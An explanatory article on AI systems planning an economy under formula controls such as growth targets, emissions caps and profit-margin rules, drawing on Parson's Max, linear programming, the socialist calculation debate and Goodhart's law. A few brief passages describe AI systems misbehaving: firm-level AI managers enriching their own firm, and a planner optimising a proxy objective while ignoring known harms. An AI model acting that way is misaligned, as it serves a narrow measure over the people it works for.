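# AI-run economies: controlling growth, resource use and profit margins by formula

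## What an AI-run economy with formula controls would be

In an AI-run economy, an AI system, rather than the owners and managers of firms, determines how much steel, bread and electricity a country makes, which firms get the inputs, and at what prices things sell. Formula control is one way to limit such a system. People fix a few numbers in advance (how fast output must grow, how much carbon the country may emit, how much profit a firm may keep) and the system works out the rest.

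Governments already announce growth targets and cap some kinds of pollution, and regulators limit what water and electricity companies may earn. No country has yet had one AI system run production to satisfy all these rules together.

### Objectives, constraints and proxies

Before a machine can plan an economy, someone must state the problem in a form it can solve. The objective is the quantity the system must maximize or minimize, such as total output or hours of work. A constraint is a condition the plan must satisfy, even if doing so leads to a worse result on the objective. If the objective is to maximize output and a constraint limits water use, the system must reject every plan that exceeds the limit, however much it would produce.

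A target is a level that some quantity has to reach, and it can enter the problem as a constraint or as part of the objective. If 3% growth is a constraint, every plan that reaches 3% passes and gets no credit for going further, whereas if growth is the objective, a higher growth rate always scores better. This choice determines how hard the system tries to raise growth.

The number is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that people value but cannot measure directly. For example, people usually want a higher gross domestic product (the market value of everything a country produces in a year) for the comfort and security that tend to come with it.

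### The three formulas

A growth target is a required rate of increase in measured output. If Y₀ is last year's output, Y is the output of the proposed plan and g is the required rate, the rule is

Y ≥ (1 + g) × Y₀

With output of $1,000 billion and a rate of 3%, the formula sets a floor of $1,030 billion for the whole economy. The formula would replace the decision about how much a country invests and how much it consumes now. That decision currently results from millions of choices by households that save, firms that build and banks that lend, which governments and central banks influence.

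A resource cap is an upper limit on the use of a resource or on emissions. It needs two kinds of input: the amount of the resource that goes into one unit of each product (r₁, r₂ and so on) and the limit R. If the plan calls for quantities x₁, x₂ and so on, then

r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … ≤ R

The calculation first gives a yes or a no. When the cap is binding, it also gives a shadow price, which is the amount by which the objective would rise if the constraint were one unit looser. Suppose the objective is output, and allowing one million more tonnes of emissions would raise output by $200 million. The shadow price of the cap is then $200 a tonne. The cap takes the decision about how much to burn or pump in total away from firms, but it doesn't determine each firm's share.

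A margin rule limits profit to a share of cost or revenue. In the cost version, with c for a product's unit cost, m for the permitted margin and p for its price,

p ≤ (1 + m) × c

A bakery with costs of $100 and a permitted margin of 8% may charge at most $108. The cost figure comes from the firm's own accounts, which gives the firm a reason to report higher costs. The rule caps the price, so it replaces the seller's pricing decision. It also interferes with investors' decisions, because high profits in an industry now draw new money into it.

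The formulas constrain one another. Suppose again that the economy produces $1,000 billion a year, and that it emits 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If next year's growth target is 3% and the emissions cap is 490 million tonnes, emissions per dollar of output have to fall by almost 5% in a year. If no available mix of technologies can do that, no plan satisfies both rules, and somebody has to decide which one to relax. The formulas also don't determine what the country should make. An economy can grow by 3% by building hospitals or by building casinos, and the choice between them has to come from the objective.

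### Parson's Max

None of this explains how an AI would get a cement works to follow the plan. The law professor Edward Parson worked through that question in unusual detail in *Max* (2020). He imagined a powerful AI called Max and asked what "running the economy" would mean in practice.

Parson's argument depends heavily on his assumptions. Max has unlimited computing power, so it can solve any well-specified problem the size of an economy. Its data is limited, however, and Parson calls data "the weakest and most troublesome link" in the chain, because somebody has to collect it, and collecting it can cost money or do harm. People still choose what to consume. Parson gives several reasons, including that he dislikes other people choosing for him and that free choices are Max's best source of information about what people want. Scarcity also continues, because production still needs materials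 and some of what people want, such as status, is scarce by nature, so consumers still have budgets and pay prices in money. Fewer people work than today, but many still do. Most of the argument assumes that they work in firms, with human or AI managers, while Max handles what passes between firms and between firms and customers.

Within that world Parson describes three versions of Max. The cement works is a convenient place to compare them.

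A quantity planner tells each firm what inputs it gets and what it must produce. A cement works, for example, might receive nine thousand tonnes of limestone on Tuesday and have to deliver six thousand tonnes of cement by the end of the month. This is the Soviet method with perfect arithmetic, and Parson thinks it still fails. Even if Max matches every delivery in the country to every need, the works can still produce bad cement. Its manager has her own interests, some freedom in how she runs the works, and knowledge that Max lacks. She can cut quality, skim off inputs, mistreat the staff or dump waste in the river, as long as Max cannot see it. Economists call this an agency problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another who cannot fully monitor them.

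More detailed orders do not solve Max's problem if the manager keeps any discretion, and if she keeps none, Parson asks why anyone would give a person the job, or want it. Abolishing firms, so that every worker answers directly to Max, reduces the problem to the scale of the individual but does not remove it. Using AI managers would change the problem, but a firm's AI might try to enrich its own firm or might work from a different idea of what is good for society.

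Parson's argument is strong, but it probably proves a little less than he wants. He holds that sensors, machine records and internal accounts already supply most of what a planner needs to know about production. A planner that well informed would also catch a good deal of the skimming and dumping. A quantity planner might therefore work, but only with surveillance so close that managers would have no decisions left to make. Parson would reject that on grounds of liberty, and many people would agree, but that is different from saying it cannot work.

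A price planner sets all prices and leaves firms to decide what to produce. Max sets the prices of limestone, fuel, labour and cement, and the works decides what to do at those prices. Profit stays in the firm, so a manager who wastes limestone now bears the loss. Parson expects this to remove much of the agency problem, provided that firms keep enough of their earnings to motivate the people who run them. So adding a tight margin rule would take away the reward that makes managers careful. Max must also suppress black markets, or people will trade at other prices. To set the right prices, it has to know, or closely estimate, everything that buyers and sellers would have revealed by bargaining.

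Parson's preferred version, a correcting planner, avoids most of that last burden. It lets markets form prices and then adds taxes or subsidies to each transaction. If the works and a builder agree on $100 a tonne, Max might show them a $30 surcharge for the carbon before they commit. Parson calls this version "Pigovian Max", after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing the harm that a trade does to outsiders. It would feel much like a sales tax, except that the amount would vary by transaction and could be negative. Parson suggests that it might be fairly unobtrusive if a small number of goods, such as fossil fuels, toxic chemicals and fertiliser, account for most of the harm.

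He also sees that traders who know a correction is coming may rig the first price or bargain less hard over it. Max would then have to compute some prices from scratch as a check, which would bring back some of the price planner's data burden.

Two of the three formulas, the resource cap and the margin rule, fit this design easily. For a resource cap, Max starts from a fixed limit, set by a political process or by Max's own analysis, and looks for the price adjustments that meet it at the lowest cost. The surcharge just high enough to hold emissions to the limit serves as the cap's shadow price. The closest Max comes to a margin rule is its treatment of rents, meaning profits above a normal return on capital. Parson proposes that Max adjust prices to capture these rents. He compares this to the way regulators limit the returns of monopoly utilities, but would apply it to any firm with large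 rents. He concedes that people will dispute what counts as a normal return, partly because it depends on how risky the business is.

Growth is the hardest of the three controls to add to Max, which has no growth target. The size of the economy depends mainly on how much weight Max's welfare function (the rule that turns many people's wellbeing into one ranking of social outcomes) gives to material consumption relative to things like a clean environment. That weight already implies how much the economy should grow, and there is no reason to expect a separate growth target to match it.

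Parson describes this as a scenario exercise that does not support strong conclusions. He claims only to have shown that AI planning is plausible if the computing power exists. He also raises the possibility of a version of Max limited to very large firms or to capital markets.

### Why the question came back in 2026

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the Financial Times's European economics commentator, devoted a column to the possibility that AI could make a planned economy workable. In what economists call the socialist calculation debate, the case against planning rested largely on the claim that no central office could gather and process enough knowledge. AI has become good at processing information, and Sandbu wrote that it might overcome this problem if it "fulfils even a portion of the promises made for it". INDEP, a network that favours democratic planning, left out that condition when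 it introduced an extract from the column in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Sandbu also wrote, more boldly, of AI "transcending price information altogether" by predicting who wants and can make what, which drew a furious reply from the blogger Streetwise Professor in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. A year before the column, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, had formally modelled how AI turns local know-how into something a headquarters can own and use, which favours central control. The economist Peter Boettke had written against the revival of planning in March 2026, as MEI's *Artificial intelligence will not allow us to centrally plan the economy* (2026) records. Even an AI company, Thinking Machines, had sided with the sceptics by July, in a statement that DBx (2026) reposted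 from the Wall Street Journal. In October the columnist Meriç Köyatası (2026) asked in Turkey, in *Yapay zekâ çağında planlama ve fiyat mekanizması kardeş olabilir mi?*, whether planning and prices could coexist, an idea closer to Parson's correcting planner than to Soviet planning.

### Evidence about a system nobody has built

All the evidence on formula control by AI is indirect, and some of it is more indirect than it looks. Theory can rule out designs or show what a design would need. For example, Parson could argue against the quantity planner without knowing how fast computers are. But theory rarely shows how large an effect will be, and its conclusions are only as sound as their assumptions, such as Parson's about data.

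The planned economies of the twentieth century provide decades of evidence on how managers respond to targets. Their planners had poor data and little computing power, and mostly worked under dictatorships, so their failures need to be sorted by cause. Those caused by slow calculation may not recur under an AI planner, but those caused by managers protecting themselves should, if Parson is right.

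Some industries in market economies are also already run partly by formula. Streetwise Professor gives the example of electricity, where American grid operators collect offers and bids by place and time, sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes, and an optimisation program then calculates which plants should run. Such cases show that a formula can work well for a single product that everyone can measure. They are weaker evidence about a whole economy, because a power company buys its fuel, turbines and labour at prices set in other markets.

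Simulations and laboratory experiments are the only settings where researchers can put an AI planner in charge, change one rule and run everything again. Their main weakness is the population, because researchers write the simulated citizens' behaviour themselves, and laboratory volunteers play for small sums and then go home. AI systems that companies and governments already use provide some of the missing evidence, since they pursue numerical targets among people with real money at stake, but each handles only a small part of what Max would.

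The evidence on whether people would put up with the limits comes from surveys, protests and votes. Researchers can ask about an AI planner directly in a survey, but answering takes little effort. Voting and protesting take more, but almost all of the votes and protests concern fuel taxes, rationing and price controls that human governments imposed.

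## Theory: could a machine compute a plan and know enough to make it?

Parson assumed his imaginary planner had all the computing power it could use and worried instead about its data. People who say that no machine could plan an economy may mean that the calculation would take too long or that nobody could supply the right numbers. Faster computers help with the first problem but may not help with the second.

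### Leontief's equation

The simplest version of a planner's calculation comes from the economist Wassily Leontief, who described an economy as a table of what each industry buys from the others. Suppose a country makes only electricity and steel. Each unit of electricity uses up 0.2 units of steel, and each unit of steel uses up 0.5 units of electricity. Households want 90 units of electricity and no steel. The power stations have to make more than 90, because the steelworks need some too. If x₁ is the output of electricity and x₂ the output of steel, then

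x₁ = 0.5x₂ + 90

x₂ = 0.2x₁

The answer is 100 units of electricity and 20 of steel. The steelworks take 10 units of the electricity, which leaves 90 for households. For any number of industries, with A for the table of requirements, d for what households want and x for the outputs, the same calculation is

x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d

where I is the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The equation gives a usable answer only if the economy makes more than it eats. In the example, a unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of electricity to produce, by way of the steel. If it took a whole unit, no amount of output would leave anything for households.

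Most governments publish tables of this kind, but the model is a crude guide to planning. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) points out that it treats all production as happening in the same period, so a power station that takes six years to build looks the same as a loaf of bread. The model also gives the planner no choices, because it has only one recipe per product and one answer for each list of demands.

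### Linear programming and shadow prices

Linear programming adds a way to choose among possible plans. Leonid Kantorovich worked it out in Leningrad in 1939, though Soviet planners never ran the whole economy with it. *Economic Networks* (2022) defines a linear program as an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, so making twice as much of something uses twice the inputs and is worth twice as much.

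Take an economy with two goods, 100 hours of labour and a carbon cap of 70 tonnes. A unit of good A needs 1 hour and 1 tonne, and is worth 3. A unit of good B needs 2 hours and 0.5 tonnes, and is worth 4.5. With a and b for the quantities, the planner has to make 3a + 4.5b as large as possible while keeping to two limits:

a + 2b ≤ 100 (hours)

a + 0.5b ≤ 70 (tonnes)

| Plan | Hours used | Tonnes used | Value |
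|---|---|---|---|
| 70 A | 70 | 70 | 210 |
| 50 B | 100 | 25 | 225 |
| 60 A and 20 B | 100 | 70 | 270 |

If the planner makes only A, it hits the carbon cap with 30 hours unused. If it makes only B, it runs out of hours with 45 tonnes to spare. The best plan, 60 A and 20 B, uses up both. On a graph, it sits at the corner where the two limits cross. A linear program like this one always has a best plan at a corner, so a computer can ignore everything in between. The simplex method, which George Dantzig and others developed in the late 1940s, steps from corner to corner, improving the plan each time.

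With one more hour available, the best plan shifts to 59⅔ A and 20⅔ B, which is worth 272, so the shadow price of an hour is 2. With one more tonne of carbon instead, the best plan is 61⅓ A and 19⅓ B, which is worth 271, so the shadow price of a tonne is 1.

At these two prices, the hours and tonnes used to make a unit of A cost 2 + 1 = 3, and those for a unit of B cost 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. Each cost equals what the good is worth, so both goods break even. Suppose an engineer then proposes good C, which needs 1 hour and 1 tonne and is worth 2.5. It would cost 3 and lose money, so the planner should not make it. If C were worth 3.5, it would make a profit, which would prove that the old plan was no longer the best one.

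*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) restates this as a theorem for an economy in which machines do all the work and all the managing. A plan is optimal, in a limited sense discussed below, if and only if there are shadow prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. In this model, what people pay sets the prices of consumer goods, while the calculation sets the prices of goods that only other producers use, such as engines that go into cars. McAllester concludes that central optimisation of this kind is "essentially equivalent" to a free market of profit-seeking agents.

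That is slightly overstated. The shadow prices come out of the same calculation as the plan, so somebody has to do that calculation or find the prices by trial and error. In a linear economy, the prices also don't determine the quantities. At 2 an hour and 1 a tonne, the firm that makes A breaks even whether it makes 60 units or 600, so the prices alone give it no reason to stop at 60. In McAllester's model, consumer prices can move as output changes, which helps determine the quantities, but the planner then has to keep measuring those prices.

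Shadow prices also hold only over a range. In the example, a tonne of carbon is worth 1 for any cap between 25 and 100 tonnes. Below 25, the planner makes only B, and giving up each tonne means making two fewer units of B, worth 9. If a government tightened the cap from 70 tonnes and expected to lose 1 per tonne, its estimate would be right for the first 45 tonnes and far too low after that.

A plan at the corner is fragile. If B turns out to need 2.1 hours rather than 2, the plan for 60 A and 20 B needs 102 hours, and the economy has only 100. Byambadash, Lkhagvasuren and Rentsen (2026), in *Input-output analysis with a sphere packing approach*, measured this problem with Mongolia's official input-output tables for 2010–2019 and 2024. The plan with the highest GDP had no room for error. They then let supply and demand differ slightly, as can happen when firms hold stocks, and looked for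 the plan furthest from every limit. That plan kept 99.73% of the maximum GDP, and it still worked in simulations when every output and every final demand deviated by up to 0.30% at once. A plan can therefore gain some safety while giving up little GDP, but 0.3% is a small error by the standards of economic statistics, and a planner would probably want much more room.

### Which plans are hard to compute

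Linear programs are easy in the sense that a method known since 1979 can solve them in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The simplex method can take exponentially long on contrived problems, but it usually works well.

Computers can now solve much larger linear programs than they once could. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, tested an approximate solver on eleven linear programs with between 125 million and 6.3 billion nonzero entries, roughly the filled cells in the planner's table of recipes. On a single machine, it solved eight of them to within 1% of the best possible value in six days or less. A leading commercial solver's main method for large problems solved three and ran out of memory on the rest. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *D-PDLP*, used a related method on eight graphics processors to solve three problems about moving many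 goods through a network, each with roughly 126 million variables, in 8 to 29 minutes.

A country with ten million products and a hundred direct inputs for each would need a table with a billion entries, which is within the range Applegate and colleagues tested. Planning week by week for a year would need 52 billion entries, and planning for each town separately would need many more. A rough annual plan for a whole country therefore looks computable today, but a detailed weekly one would need shortcuts or a lot more hardware.

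Fast solvers can also return inaccurate answers. Applegate and colleagues report that another fast solver, run on a scheduling problem for the Irish electricity grid, stopped after 40 seconds with an answer more than 13% away from the optimum. It had treated the constraints as satisfied although the plan still broke them slightly.

The correspondence between plans and prices breaks down when things come only in lumps. In the two-good example, suppose that a plant for A makes exactly 50 units and a plant for B exactly 30. One plant of each would be closest to the old plan, but that needs 110 hours, and two A plants would break the carbon cap. The best available plan is a single A plant, worth 150, which leaves half the hours idle. One extra hour would add nothing, while ten would add 135 because both plants would then fit, and no single price per hour can describe that.

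The number of possible plans also doubles with every plant the planner could build, so 40 possible plants give about a trillion combinations. A problem with many combinations can still be solvable. Dantzig showed that linear programming can match workers to jobs without trying every match, which in one example in *Economic Networks* would take even ten billion parallel processing threads 2.5 × 10²⁰ years. Nobody has found a similarly fast method for choosing plants whose capacities must add up exactly to a given total, a problem that computer scientists call Subset Sum. The best known methods take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n plants in the worst case, which is about a million steps for 40 plants and about 10³⁰ for 200. The problem is much easier if the total only has to be nearly right.

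Increasing returns, where each unit gets cheaper as output grows, cause a different problem. Suppose a railway costs 1,000 to build and 1 to carry each passenger. Once it is built, anyone who values the trip at more than 1 should travel, so the efficient fare is 1. At that fare, the railway recovers none of its building cost. A planner that closed everything that failed to break even would close the railway even if it was well worth having. A planner that improved its plan in small steps might never build it, because a few passengers don't justify the cost. This limits McAllester's theorem, which is a first-order condition. It rules out small improvements to the plan, but a very different plan could still be much better.

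Computer scientists do not know how hard the hard problems are. Many belong to a class called NP, in which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer even if finding one is slow. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same.

Until October 2026, sceptics about planning could also appeal to a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions ("build plant 1, or build plant 7, or don't build plant 9"). The hypothesis was that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. OpenAI refuted it that month with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another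 refutation, and an internal Claude model found its core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

But the refutation doesn't make planning any faster. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum, and that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

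How well solvers do on ordinary problems matters more to a planner. Fortnow believes that P and NP are different, but he writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that this could be true even if solvers work fine on the problems people care about. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says that, codebreaking aside, examples of real problems that still need P = NP are running out. The argument from hardness is also weak because it applies to markets too, since a market consists of people and computers following procedures. If no procedure can find the perfect allocation quickly, the market can't either, and a planner only has to do about as well as the market.

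### Mises, Lange and Hayek

So far every number has been given, including the two hours that good B takes and the 4.5 at which people value it. The socialist calculation debate was about where such numbers come from.

In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling retells the debate over economic planning. It began in Vienna after the First World War, when Otto Neurath argued that wartime planning had shown that a government could run a complex economy, perhaps even without money. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920. He accepted the socialists' goal of raising living standards but argued that their means could not achieve it. If the state owns every mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Without prices, a planner can't work out what a tonne of copper would have been worth in some other use, and so can't tell which of the many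 things engineers could build are worth the copper.

Kantorovich's work answers part of this. Nobody in the two-good economy owns or trades carbon, yet a tonne has a price of 1, which follows from the recipes and what people will pay for A and B. If Mises meant that prices for the means of production can arise only from trade in them, he was wrong. His argument is much stronger if the recipes and the values are unknown.

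In 1936, Oskar Lange agreed that a planner needs prices, but proposed that a planning board set them by trial and error. Suppose the board starts with a price of 1 for an hour of labour and 1 for a tonne. Good A then costs 2 to make and sells for 3, good B costs 2.5 and sells for 4.5, and the managers of both want to expand. Hours and tonnes run short, so the board raises the prices. At 3 for an hour and 1 for a tonne, A costs 4 and B costs 6.5. Nobody wants to produce, labour stands idle, and the board lowers the price of an hour again. In principle it ends up at 2 for an hour and 1 for a tonne. The scheme is attractive because the board can set prices by watching for shortages and surpluses, without learning the recipes.

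Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1945 essay that this missed the point, because economists who wrote down the planner's problem had assumed that the data were already in one place. In a real society they never are. A shipper knows which lorry is going home half empty, and a foreman knows which machine overheats after lunch. Such knowledge is scattered and often out of date within hours, and some of it is tacit, meaning that people can act on it but couldn't write it down. Markets make use of it through prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know why. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a simulation that compares planners with markets, still makes the kind of assumption Hayek criticised, because it gives its planner a table of recipes that its market agents don't use.

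Hayek also objected directly that Lange's board would change prices too slowly, and could do so only for standard goods, because a machine built to order has no queue for the board to watch. An AI that revised millions of prices every minute would mostly solve the first problem and partly solve the second. It would help less with using the foreman's knowledge of his machine, unless that knowledge could somehow reach the planner.

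### When central control beats local control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens if it can. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain's head office and two branch managers. Each manager decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can spell out, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards all three bargain over the gains. Each one's share depends on how much they add to the groups they could have joined, including a group of one. A manager who could do well alone therefore gets more, and has more reason to make the effort.

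Two numbers decide the outcome. The coordination multiplier λ measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one (1 means no gain). The autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the effort's value that a manager could still get with a café of his own and no headquarters. Let V be the value of a little extra effort when one manager works with headquarters and one café. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for that effort is

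λV/6 if headquarters owns the cafés

V/6 + αV/2 if the managers own them

The fractions come from the bargaining rule. The first reward is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. The paper's first proposition is that this condition is enough for central ownership to produce more in total, because headquarters also has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns everything. If a manager could keep a fifth of the value alone, central ownership is sure to produce more once coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60%. If a manager could keep none of it alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

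The second proposition restores Hayek's premise by assuming that only the manager on the spot can hold the local knowledge and that a café is useless without it. Headquarters may own both cafés, but when it deals with one manager it can't run the other café, so the multiplier λ drops out of the comparison. The only remaining difference is the extra reward a manager gets from owning the café, so local ownership produces more, however valuable coordination might have been.

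The choice therefore depends on whether knowledge can be transferred, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is making more of it transferable. Software turns paper records into data. Machine learning captures skilled workers' habits from transcripts and eye-tracking, including habits the workers couldn't have described. It also finds patterns in sales or card payments that no person would notice. Once headquarters can own what the manager knows, the first condition applies again. Something similar happened on a small scale in the 1980s, when headquarters software at Mrs. Fields Cookies worked out when each shop should mix dough, which cookies it should promote and whether it needed more staff.

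A third proposition deals with how much headquarters can take in. If it can process only K of the N local businesses, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 branches and α at 0.2, coordination would have to make effort about twelve times as valuable if headquarters can process only ten branches, but just over 20% more valuable if it can process all 100. The result therefore depends heavily on processing power, which is what AI has most obviously improved.

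Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that work against centralizing decisions. Machines do worse in rare situations with little data. Signals take time to travel, which is why a rover on Mars has to steer itself. People may want a human judge or doctor. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect at least the first of these forces to weaken as AI improves.

The model is convincing for café chains but less so for whole economies, to which the paper also applies its conclusion. A chain buys its ovens and coffee beans at market prices, and customers who could go elsewhere decide what its cakes are worth, so V is known. If every business in the country belonged to one headquarters, those outside prices would disappear and the problem that Mises raised would return. The model also starts with knowledge that somebody already has, but a manager who expects headquarters to copy whatever she learns has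 less reason to learn it. The paper itself warns that centralisation may weaken people's incentives to invest in their skills.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In Knowledge Problem, Kiesling objects to AI planning by distinguishing computation, which works on data, from economic calculation, in which people judge what they would have to give up. In her account, people notice something, form a judgement and act on it before there is any data to record, such as a price or a sale. She draws on the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, who argue that profit and loss sort worthwhile projects from merely possible ones. If nobody risks anything on a project, there is no profit or loss to learn from.

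If good C is a new product that nobody has sold yet, the 2.5 or 3.5 in the earlier example doesn't exist anywhere, in a database or in a customer's head, so a bigger computer can't look it up.

Parson's planner could run a trial, though. It still has paying customers, so it could put a thousand units of C in the shops and see what happened, as companies do all the time. Kiesling is right that AI can't do economic calculation without human input, but a planner that sells things to shoppers gets that input from them. Her argument establishes that a planner needs real customers and real experiments, but not that private investors have to own the factories. She says she has no strong theory of what the distinction implies for where to draw the line between market and state.

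Who should pick the experiments is still a hard question. In a market, an inventor turned down by nine investors can go to a tenth, who risks their own money. If a single planner with a single forecast rejects an idea, the inventor has nowhere else to seek funding. The planner could set aside resources for ideas it expects to fail, or let several AI systems with different forecasts compete for funds, though the second option would partly recreate a market. It is unknown whether one system could match the variety of bets that thousands of people make.

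Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) announced a more drastic-sounding obstacle in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*. They have turned Mises's theory of human action into axioms of formal logic, and they intend to add production, ownership, exchange and money. They state that once the theory includes production, every possible computer program can be imitated by some economy within it. Deciding whether an economy can reach a given target would then be as hard as deciding whether a program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so the planner's problem would be undecidable.

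They have not published the proof, and the 2026 paper lists the result as future research. The paper does prove more basic results, including a version of the law of diminishing marginal utility. They don't present the planned result as replacing the arguments of Mises and Hayek, and they say that it doesn't rule out an all-knowing planner. Its largest limit is that it would be a theorem about a general method for every economy the axioms allow, so it would be of little use to a planning ministry, which has only one economy to plan. If the ministry's plan has an end date and a finite list of options, a computer can answer the question by checking the options one by one, however slowly.

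### Why anyone would tell the planner the truth

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist who teaches machine learning, points to a more practical difficulty in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which is that people may not report their preferences truthfully. His department at the University of Pennsylvania asks about 32 lecturers what they would like to teach, then finds the best timetable in a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. He might not much mind teaching a large new course, and the students would benefit, but nobody would pay him for the extra work, so he asks for a small class on an old topic.

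Suppose the department copied Lange and asked each lecturer to name a price for each course. A lecturer who suspected that his colleagues hated the large course would name a high price for it, even if he didn't mind teaching it himself. His colleagues would expect this and adjust their own prices. Once the timetable was done, the department still wouldn't know how much work each lecturer put into the lectures.

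He has two other objections to planning by AI. The first is a shortage of data. There were only 292 quarters of reliable American output figures from 1947 to 2019, and the oldest describe an economy that no longer exists. His 2020 rule of thumb that a complex neural network needs about ten million labelled examples is dated, because later systems carry over a lot of what they learn from other material. But however good the software is, only four new quarters of data arrive each year. The second objection is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. People change their behaviour when the rules change, so data collected under the old rules are a poor guide to behaviour under the new ones. An AI trained on data from today's firms would have no examples of how they behave under an economy-wide margin rule. Trials in a few regions would help, but they wouldn't show what happens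 to wages and prices when every region changes at once.

The timetable is his best argument, though it shows something slightly different from what he uses it to show. The University of Pennsylvania has this problem even though it is a private university in a market economy. Hidden preferences and hidden effort occur wherever one person makes decisions based on what others report. That includes every large company, yet large companies survive, partly because they can see some of the work directly, and AI will let them see more. So the problem is a matter of degree, and it grows with the number of things a planner has to ask about. A national planner would have to ask about an enormous number of things, and a false answer about a steelworks would matter more than one about a lecture course.

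Fernández-Villaverde concludes that societies should rely on simple rules, such as voluntary exchange and keeping agreements. He compares the way courts and merchants developed these rules over centuries to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and he thinks the process led to the best solution. This is hard to accept, because trial and reward often settles on something better than similar options but not the best overall, as McAllester's step-by-step planner would. The rules that served medieval merchants were also never tested on carbon emissions.

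Still, his point about reporting can apply to the formulas. A margin rule depends on the costs that firms report. Under a resource cap with tradable permits, somebody has to measure emissions, but no firm has to reveal what cutting them would cost.

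## Theory: growth, resource and profit targets as things to optimise

Even if every firm reports honestly and all the planner's recipes are right, the plan can turn out badly. The planner optimises only what is in its objective, and people care about other things too.

In the two-good economy, the best plan was 60 A and 20 B, worth 270. Suppose making each B also pollutes a river, causing damage worth 3.5, and the objective omits this damage. The plan still scores 270, but it causes damage worth 70, so it is really worth 200. Making 70 A and no B would be worth 210, but the planner rejects that plan because it scores 60 less.

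With 160 hours of labour instead of 100, the planner switches to 40 A and 60 B, which raises the measured value from 270 to 390 but lowers the real value from 200 to 180. If the government lowers the carbon cap from 70 tonnes to 40, the planner shifts towards B, which needs less carbon, and the damage to the river doubles.

Once someone has measured the damage to the river, the objective is easy to correct. If it counts each B as 1 instead of 4.5, the best plan is 70 A. But people have to notice the damage first. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the general point that, for an AI system, the proxy is the objective. The system may know a lot about rivers, but this objective doesn't reward it for acting on that knowledge.

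### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government uses them for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually state it, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of this failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

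Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary estimation error. Suppose a ministry estimates the value of a thousand projects and builds the ten with the highest estimates. Those ten estimates will be too high on average, because overestimated projects are more likely to reach the top ten. If the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as the true values do, a project estimated at 20 above average is really worth about 10 above. It is still a good project, and the planner can correct for the error by discounting high estimates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat.

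Discounting may not be enough if very large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If huge errors are more common than huge successes, the relationship reverses among the top scores, where a higher measure tends to mean a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this reversal as a move from useless to harmful optimisation.

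*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a proxy that tracks true value in ordinary use but fails when optimised. Three possible outputs of an AI system have true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The system's score, which also rewards an irrelevant feature, is 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. In ordinary use the worst output appears only 2% of the time, so the score and the true value have a correlation of about 0.88. But a system that always picks the output with the highest score picks the worst one every time. A strong correlation between GDP and wellbeing in today's data is therefore weak evidence that GDP would be a safe objective.

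In extremal Goodhart, the measure works over the usual range and fails outside it. People in richer countries mostly live longer, but the data come from economies in which people also had time to sleep and take holidays, so they don't show what happens if a planner gets its growth from 80-hour weeks. This failure is harder to anticipate than ordinary error because the relationship can change suddenly and nobody has observed the new conditions.

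Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises pupils' grades by changing them. Similarly, electricity use tends to rise with output, but a planner could raise electricity use without raising output by leaving the street lights on all day.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. In the usual story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. A firm that pads its costs under a margin rule does much the same thing.

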